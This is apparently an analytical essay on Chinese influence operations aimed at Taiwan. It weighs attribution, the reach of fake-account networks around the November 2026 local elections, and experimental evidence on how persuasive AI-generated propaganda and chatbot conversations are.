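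An account's apparent location is limited evidence of who runs it, because a virtual private network can disguise it. The Taiwan FactCheck Center found 56 suspicious accounts that post AI-generated doctors giving health advice, or videos praising Taiwan's food and hospitals. Domino Theory reports that more than half used internet addresses in Taiwan, and the rest used addresses in the United States, Hong Kong and elsewhere. The centre's chief executive, Eve Chiu, believes that teams are building an audience to use in a crisis. That concern is reasonable, but nobody has established who the teams are.

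Identifying the state body is harder still, and it matters most for judging the PLA. Two reports of the same NSB analysis give different lists. Focus Taiwan names the Party's Central Publicity Department and the Ministry of Public Security as directing the work on commentator databases and bots. The Taipei Times names the internet regulator, the Party's United Front Work Department and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. Both reports may have shortened a longer list. Someone who read only one would attribute the bots to the police or to the military, depending on which report it was.

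This confusion is most damaging in the case of Spamouflage, which Google calls Dragonbridge. Commentators routinely cite the network as a PLA operation, although the Department of Defense links it to the police. Its record is therefore weak evidence about the PLA, whether sceptics cite its small audience or others cite its size as cause for alarm.

The police may also have different aims from the PLA, such as harassing critics abroad or showing superiors a high output, that don't require a large audience. Some of the evidence about the police still applies to the PLA, since both face the same platform defences and can hire the same companies. If one well-staffed Chinese body has struggled for years to attract real users, the task is probably hard for the others too.

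Some of the most effective material may not involve fake accounts at all. A joint investigation by Reuters and IORG, a Taiwanese research group, found that Chinese state media increasingly amplify real Taiwanese critics of the ruling DPP. Malay Mail's *Chinese state media amplify Taiwan opposition voices to undermine DPP government* (2026) gives the example of Holger Chen, a bodybuilder popular with younger people, who wished the "motherland" a happy birthday on a livestream that Chinese outlets then circulated in clips. The outlets also cited five retired senior officers known for criticising Taiwan's defences. A count of fake accounts would miss this material, because the speakers are real and the audience may be too. Attribution also differs, because Beijing chose what to amplify but, as far as is known, did not write it.

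FPRI's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026), drawing on reports by Doublethink Lab, describes a similar change among the bots. Since the 2022 local elections, operators have relied less on content farms and focused more on spreading existing stories.

Accusations of outside interference no longer come only from the DPP's side. ChinaTalk's *AI Slopaganda in the KMT Election* reports that during an internal election in the opposition Kuomintang, the candidate Hau Lung-bin complained about "overseas" accounts, and his ally Jaw Shaw-kong accused China directly. Hau relied on an NSB finding that at least half of a group of YouTube accounts were posting from outside Taiwan. His use of the finding makes the bureau's warnings harder to dismiss as partisan. As in other cases, though, a location outside Taiwan had to serve as a proxy for a link to China.

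### How many real people see the posts?

The useful measure of reach is organic engagement, meaning views, replies and shares from real users. Platforms can estimate it because they see which accounts belong to the same network. Outsiders mostly see the public totals, which an operator can inflate.

Oxford Analytica, a political risk consultancy, reports that the bots in Chinese campaigns aimed at the United States operate in groups. In each group, a main account publishes a post and other accounts quickly reply to it or repost it. The engagement figures can look high, but researchers attribute them to sharing by other Chinese bots, and few people outside the network pass the material on. The consultancy judges the impact to be limited so far but warns that a single false story could still go viral and do considerable damage.

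Campaigns aimed at Taiwan have used much the same structure. Before the January 2024 presidential election, Graphika, an American company that analyses social networks, identified more than 800 Facebook profiles and 13 pages centred on a persona called "Agitate Taiwan". The persona posted videos every day on YouTube and TikTok, and the Facebook accounts, which were probably fake, shared them, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Most of the content had been taken down by the time Graphika published. The profiles largely served to spread one persona's videos, so their number can make the operation seem larger than it was.

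Spamouflage tried a newer format, AI-generated news anchors, before the same election, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank cited by Jao. Jerry Yu, an analyst at Doublethink Lab, told Taiwan News that December 2023 was a turning point, when operators began releasing false stories about the "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Synthetic presenters let a network turn one script into many videos at little cost. That is an advance in production, but it doesn't show that the videos attracted more viewers.

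Other Taiwanese cases have been small. China opposed the recall votes of July and August 2025 because they targeted legislators friendly to it. Before the votes, Doublethink Lab found 51 accounts posing as Taiwanese women on dating sites, which together posted the same anti-DPP slogan 91 times, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks false information. The network that Meta reported removing in March 2026 had to pay for some of its audience. Advertising puts material in front of real people, but it doesn't require persuading them to share it.

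Some evidence suggests that higher-quality material performs better, as Microsoft found with AI images in 2023. The AI doctors and patriotic videos that the Taiwan FactCheck Center is tracking have attracted thousands of Taiwanese subscribers.

These exceptions suggest a bias in the evidence. Crude networks are easy to catch and attribute, and real users ignore them. An account with a convincing personality and a real following is harder to detect and, once detected, harder to attribute. Platform reports therefore probably understate the reach of Chinese activity as a whole, though nobody can say by how much. It does not follow that every popular anti-DPP account is secretly Chinese.

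### The Threads accounts of November 2026

Taiwan's local elections on 28 November 2026 produced three sets of figures within about two weeks, and they are easy to run together.

The first concerns nearly 2,700 Threads accounts that Taiwanese officials flagged to Meta. *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says almost all were less than four months old. A government report on 2,400 of them sorted them into 27 clusters with similar Chinese names and different numbers, a sign that someone had created them in batches. About 74% listed China as their location, 25% listed none and 1% listed Russia. The government report concluded that operators "in China or Russia" had made them, probably to influence the elections.

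Meta removed the accounts and said its systems had already disabled many of them. But it called them "low-quality fake accounts" and said that none had posted about the election and most had no followers.

The officials described the accounts quite differently. One told Reuters that the accounts often began with everyday subjects such as fortune-telling, then attacked the government and announced that they were giving up on voting. Three days earlier, SETN had reported, also citing security officials, that more than 2,000 Chinese and Russian accounts had switched from lifestyle, sport and group buying to long political posts. Meta and the officials cannot both be right about every account on the list. The officials may have been describing a minority of the accounts, or a different batch. They may also have counted general attacks on the government, which Meta might not class as election-related,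 although a post about refusing to vote is hard to class as anything else.

Meta's description deserves more weight for the flagged list, because the company can see each account's posts and followers and made a categorical statement about them. It also fits the other details, since an operator trying to pass as Taiwanese would hardly list China as a location. The new accounts with numbered names and no followers could be ordinary commercial spam, or accounts that an operator had not yet used. In either case, they had reached few people when Meta removed them.

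The second set is about 260 accounts that spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, most aimed at DPP politicians and policies. Officials also flagged these accounts to Meta and attributed them to the Chinese campaign. According to a government report, the videos drew 2.35 million interactions, including comments and shares. That is an average of about 9,000 interactions per account and 1,100 per video.

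Averages like these can mislead, because attention on social media is usually very uneven. If one video had drawn a million interactions, the other 2,149 would average about 630 each. If a few more had also done well, the typical video might have had almost none. The median, or a list of the ten most popular videos, would be much more informative than the total. Interactions can also come from bots, people arguing against the video, or one person commenting many times.

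Doublethink Lab supplied the third set on 4 December. Its researchers found suspected China-linked Threads accounts that had published thousands of posts, mostly critical of the DPP. CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reports that posts from 100 of these accounts had received more than 25 million views. That averages more than 250,000 views per account, which would be a substantial audience. But the 100 were part of a larger group, and if they were its most popular members, the average is a poor guide to the rest. Although the total slightly exceeds Taiwan's population, it doesn't show that everyone there saw a post, because a heavy user may account for dozens of views.

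The 100 accounts together had about a quarter of the audience of one very popular politician, Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei. His personal Threads page had passed 100 million views by 1 November, according to SETN's *沈伯洋Threads瀏覽破億！* (2026) ("Puma Shen's Threads views pass 100 million!"). The comparison is rough because the periods and counting methods may differ.

Nothing made public so far shows that the three sets are the same accounts. Tseng (曾; 2026), in *中國疑大舉介入台灣選舉！* ("China suspected of large-scale interference in Taiwan's elections!"), pointed out that Meta's reply mainly concerned the flagged fake accounts and that readers could not assume the video accounts were the same batch. If Meta's description is accurate, the flagged accounts cannot be the ones Doublethink Lab studied, since those published political posts that people saw. Meta's statement about the 2,700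 accounts therefore does not conflict with the figures for the videos or the views. The lab's accounts and the 260 video accounts could overlap, so adding the three sets together would be a mistake.

Each source has something at stake. The NSB and the anonymous officials work for a government whose ruling party was the main target, and an intelligence agency has reason to stress the threat it exists to counter. They may also have evidence they cannot publish. Meta has an interest in showing that its defences work and that the fakes it missed did no harm.

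Doublethink Lab specialises in what it calls "malign Chinese influence", and Puma Shen headed it in 2020 (Taipei Times, 2020). The AI videos also targeted Shen, and some alleged that Shen had bullied others as a student, which Shen denies. SETN's *洋流太瘋狂！沈伯洋Threads粉絲破100萬 蔡英文後「台灣第二人」* (2026) reports that Shen narrowly lost the race. The connection does not make the lab's numbers wrong, but because the lab counted hostile posts about its former head's party, outsiders need the list of accounts, the views for each one and the grounds for calling them Chinese.

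## Does exposure change minds, votes or public debate?

A post with a million views may leave its readers' opinions unchanged. Researchers have three main ways to study whether propaganda works. They can show it to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who did not see it. They can survey the public to see whether people with more exposure hold different views. Or they can count how often a subject comes up in public debate before and after a campaign introduces a story. Random assignment is the best way to separate cause from coincidence, but experiments usually create conditions that are rare on Threads or Facebook.

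### Experiments on belief

The early evidence on AI-written propaganda comes from GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns that Iran or Russia had probably run, and had GPT-3 write new articles on the same topics. They surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the article's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. Agreement rose to 52.7% when a person improved the prompts and chose the best of three outputs.

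These effects are large partly because the claims were obscure. One was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Few readers would have had a settled view on that, and respondents answered straight after reading. A Taiwanese voter's opinion of the ruling DPP would be much harder to change. The small gap between the human-written and machine-written versions is more useful here, because it suggests that AI's main contribution is to save labour.

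DC Weekly, a Russian-linked propaganda site that posed as an American news outlet, copied articles from other sites until 20 September 2023, when it began using AI to rewrite them. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative propaganda* that it then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period. They showed 880 American adults articles about Ukraine from before and after the change, and found no significant loss of persuasiveness or credibility. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, and the study did not measure how many people read the extra articles.

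Chatbots can also persuade people through conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) describes an experiment in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved them 2.94 points (41%) further than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies that the message alone moved them about 7 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

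The study also found that tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points on average, so the personalised messages in GoLaxy's files may be less effective than the company hoped. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly better than generic ones. It found no clear gain from interaction either, which conflicts with the British result. But Hackenburg and colleagues raised a small open-weight model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an earlier version of GPT-4o, by using a second model to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies. That second model was a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, so the result does not show that a Chinese operator could get the same gain without a leading American model.

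Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, tested chatbots during national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and found larger effects than video advertisements typically have. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 participants talked with a chatbot for about six minutes. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Kamala Harris's supporters moved almost four points out of 100 towards Donald Trump after talking with a pro-Trump bot. A bot that agreed with the participant had little effect. About a third of the overall effect Lin and colleagues measured remained more than a month later.

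In the longest follow-up, most of the persuasive effect had faded. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with ordinary people, professional canvassers and champion debaters in experiments with 6,923 participants. The chatbots were more persuasive than every group. When 2,782 of the participants were surveyed again five to ten months after the conversations, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

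### From a survey to a feed

The participants in these experiments had agreed to read or talk, and the conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes. People running fake accounts can't count on that much attention, because a Threads user can scroll past a post in a second. Most of the Chinese accounts that researchers have described publish posts rather than hold long conversations with individual readers.

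Participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas a fake account hides its purpose and author. This concealment could make the account more persuasive, because readers are off their guard, but a stranger online also has little authority. The 2026 study cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect, so disclosure probably matters less than attention.

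A bot that has to pass as human also loses some of its persuasive advantage. In the 2026 study, the chatbots' advantage over people seemed to come from volume. They wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had trained against it. A Threads persona that answered every comment instantly with 300 words would be easy to recognize as a bot. Still, matching a champion debater at very little cost would be a considerable asset to an operator who could get people to talk.

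There is less evidence from real feeds that exposure changes minds. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) cites two studies of Twitter users who encountered accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, and neither found a change in attitudes or votes. Those accounts predate today's AI. Experiments that show people a claim only once can also miss the effect of repetition. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the "illusory truth effect", in which people judge a claim more likely to be true after seeing it several times. AI makes it easy to repeat one claim in many wordings.

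A rough calculation shows how much depends on the audience, starting from the 25 million views Doublethink Lab counted for 100 suspected China-linked Threads accounts.

| Step | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 25 million | 25 million |
| Share from real users in Taiwan (assumed) | 50% | 100% |
| Posts seen per person (assumed) | 10 | 5 |
| People reached | 1.25 million | 5 million |
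| Share who read attentively (assumed) | 10% | 50% |
| Attentive readers who change their answer (assumed) | 5% | 19% |
| Opinions changed at first | 6,250 | 475,000 |
| Still changed after a month, if one-third last | about 2,100 | about 158,000 |

The 19% is the effect of GPT-3's articles in the Goldstein experiment, and the one-third comes from the chatbot studies. Neither was measured on Threads. The other assumptions are guesses, and the table is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened.

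The two results differ by a factor of about 75. Assumptions about audience and attention account for a factor of 20, and assumptions about persuasiveness for a factor of less than 4. Better data on who saw the posts would therefore narrow the range more than another persuasion experiment would. The generous column is probably far too high, because many people who read posts attacking the DPP already dislike it. It is also much easier to change someone's answer in a survey than their vote.

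### Surveys in Taiwan

All of these experiments took place in North America or Europe. FPRI describes a Doublethink Lab telephone survey in Taiwan that compared people's party loyalties and information sources with their beliefs. Supporters of the two main opposition parties, the Kuomintang (KMT) and the Taiwan People's Party, tended to agree more with rumours linked to China than supporters of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) did. People who got their information from influencers, online creators and fan pages, which Chinese campaigns have targeted heavily, also tended to agree more with these rumours.

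FPRI considers the correlation significant but accepts that it does not establish cause. Someone who already distrusts the DPP is more likely to believe a rumour against it and to follow pages that publish such rumours. Chinese operators also choose these audiences because they are receptive. The same pattern would therefore appear in the survey even if the campaigns had never changed anyone's mind.

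The survey also does not separate the effects of Chinese operations from those of domestic politics, because the same stories circulate in both. In December 2021 a rumour began in Taiwan that the United States was hollowing out the chipmaker TSMC and would abandon the island once production had moved. Media groups linked to the Party's United Front Work Department then published exaggerated versions. A person who believes the story today might have heard it from a Chinese account, a Taiwanese politician or a neighbour. Changes in trust in the United States are especially hard to attribute, because Taiwanese people can also lose that trust by following American politics.

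*Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that by 16 November 2026 Taiwan's police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation. Judicial authorities were investigating 145 of them, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects. The police agency's deputy head, Kuo Shih-Chieh, said the perpetrators hid their locations, which made it hard to determine whether the disinformation came from China.

AI-made content is not a reliable sign of Chinese involvement either. Dartmouth's *How AI-Generated Cartoons Reshaped Taiwan's 2024 Protests* (2026) describes a study of 62,321 Threads posts about the Bluebird Movement, which opposed a law expanding the legislature's powers. The researchers found cute AI-generated cartoons that served as partisan attacks. Posts against the movement received 28% more views, but users reposted those in favour 45% more often, so which side appears more influential depends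 on whether influence is measured by views or reposts.

An experiment could separate the effect of Chinese posts from that of similar domestic ones. Researchers would show one group of Taiwanese participants real posts from Chinese campaigns, a second group domestic posts with a similar message, and a third group neither. Several weeks later, they would ask all three groups how much they trust the United States and how willing they are to fight. No experimental design could make the answers about fighting fully reliable, because people may not know how they would behave in a war.

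### The local elections of November 2026

The DPP won 10 of the 22 top local posts on 28 November 2026, up from five in 2022, according to Ha (2026) in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*. It gained six, including the large city of Taichung, and lost only the island county of Penghu. The KMT won 11 and kept Taipei and New Taipei.

Nobody knows how the DPP, the Chinese campaign's main target, would have done without it, so neither the party's overall gain of five posts nor the KMT's victory in Taipei is evidence of whether the campaign worked. Even if the campaign lowered the DPP's vote share by one percentage point everywhere, the party could still have gained five posts, because it started from a poor result in 2022 and local elections also depend on candidates, incumbents and local issues. The same point might have mattered in Taipei, where the DPP's Puma Shen lost narrowly.

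The result weighs against the strongest claim, that Beijing can swing Taiwanese elections as it likes. Ha thinks the DPP's gains make it more likely to win the 2028 national elections, which is presumably the opposite of what Beijing wanted. But an effect of one or two percentage points in either direction would not show up in the vote totals.

### Is engagement the wrong test?

Many researchers argue that votes and "likes" are the wrong measures of success, because the campaigns may have other aims. Jao suggests that one aim is to distract the public and change the subject. This suggestion draws on research into posts that the Chinese government wrote for its own citizens, so it is indirect evidence about Taiwan. Jao also mentions the "liar's dividend", which is a politician's ability to dismiss genuine evidence as fake once people know that fakes are easy to make. A fake video could contribute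 to this even if nobody believed it.

Others emphasise distrust. Kuo told reporters that false posts from overseas, many of them unrelated to the election, were meant to make people doubt the government and the democratic system. Praise can also create distrust. In October 2026, Facebook pages published gushing posters about Puma Shen, and a city councillor from a rival party implied that Shen's campaign had paid for them. Some of the accounts that Taiwanese officials flagged reportedly discouraged voting. The head of the Taiwan FactCheck Center suspects that accounts with no obvious political purpose may be gathering followers for use in a crisis.

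Low average engagement also matters less if an operator needs only an occasional success. *A Russian fake news ring was struggling then it targeted USAID* (2025) quotes the analyst Bodnar as saying that if one video in a hundred gets traction, "that's a win". The other 99 may still waste fact-checkers' time. AI strengthens this argument by making failed attempts cheaper to produce.

The best measurement of such an effect comes from Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, where Warren and colleagues studied a Russian campaign that Microsoft calls Storm-1516. Between July 2023 and December 2024, the campaign released 11 invented stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife. The researchers counted words from the stories that people had hardly ever used about the couple, such as "Bugatti" and "Cartier", and compared the four weeks before each release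 with the five weeks after.

In the first week, posts containing a story's keywords rose from almost nothing to about 8% of all posts on X that mentioned the Zelenskyys. The increase was about one percentage point in the second week and had effectively disappeared by the fourth. The stories also added to talk of corruption in general, which rose from about 10% of posts to 17% in the first week and then returned to normal. Warren and colleagues estimate that the 11 stories made corruption about 10% more prominent over the 18 months than it would otherwise have been. Google searches followed a similar pattern, which suggests that real people were paying attention.

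The Clemson researchers' explanation is that propaganda can work without persuading anyone. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill argues that a campaign can influence policymakers by changing what they think the public believes. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, shared the false story that Zelenskyy had bought yachts and used it to argue against funding Ukraine, although she may have opposed the funding anyway. The researchers also argue that earlier studies could miss indirect effects. If a false story changes the whole debate, people who never saw the original post may still hear the story from someone else, so comparing them with people who did see the post will understate its effect.

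The study has weaknesses. The 11 stories were only about a sixth of the campaign's known output, and researchers may never have noticed stories that failed completely. Some of the posts with the keywords were probably jokes or rebuttals, though the separate measure of corruption talk excluded fact-checks. Fake accounts might have inflated the totals, but the results held up when the researchers removed the accounts with the fewest followers.

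The 8% figure does not apply to most of the Chinese campaigns that platforms have exposed. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign disinformation, examined 77 stories from the Russian campaign Storm-1516 and found that paid influencers with large followings did most of the spreading. It found no widespread use of bot networks. China's Spamouflage, by contrast, consists of fake accounts that real users mostly ignore. AI seems to have played a supporting role in the Russian case. DC Weekly helped spread the yacht story, and its AI-written articles probably served to make the site look like a real newspaper.

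Other Chinese methods are closer to the Russian one. Chinese state media circulate clips of real Taiwanese critics who already have an audience. According to FPRI, Puma Shen told a congressional hearing that China also funds marketing companies and influencers who spread disinformation. If such payments are common, the Clemson result is a reasonable guide to what they could achieve, but one politician's testimony is not enough to show that they are common.

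### Making the claim testable

Sceptics reasonably object that the argument about hidden aims is untestable, because its proponents can explain away any sign of failure. If few people see a campaign's posts, they can say its operators are preparing for a crisis. If the DPP wins, they can say the aim was distrust, and if trust holds steady, that the effect will take years. Exaggerating the threat can also do harm. Warren and colleagues quote a warning from *Foreign Affairs* that a fixation on foreign disinformation can encourage a "conspiratorial outlook". A government that blames Beijing for every hostile post could therefore add to the distrust it fears.

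The argument becomes testable if its supporters name an aim and a measure before they see the results.

| Possible aim | What to measure | What would count against success |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Share of posts and searches about a planted story, before and after its release | No rise among real users |
| Distrust | Trust in government, elections and the United States, in repeated interviews with the same people | Exposed people change no more than similar people who were not exposed |
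| Lower turnout | Voting rates in groups the posts reached and in similar groups they missed | No difference |
| Influence on elites | Politicians and major media repeating a story that began in the campaign | They ignore it, or were already saying it |
| Preparation for a crisis | Real followers of suspect accounts, and the spread of their posts during a PLA exercise | Few followers, and little spread when tension is high |

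The test for distraction may be the easiest to run. Warren told Jackson that most of the Clemson analysis required only the number of posts containing certain words, not the posts themselves. Researchers could use the same method to track the false "secret history" of former president Tsai Ing-wen, which Chinese operators promoted before the 2024 election, because it has a distinctive title. Tests that depend on knowing who saw a post are harder because they require data from the platforms. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, DiResta (2026) warns that researchers' access to such data is shrinking, which makes claims about bots harder to check.
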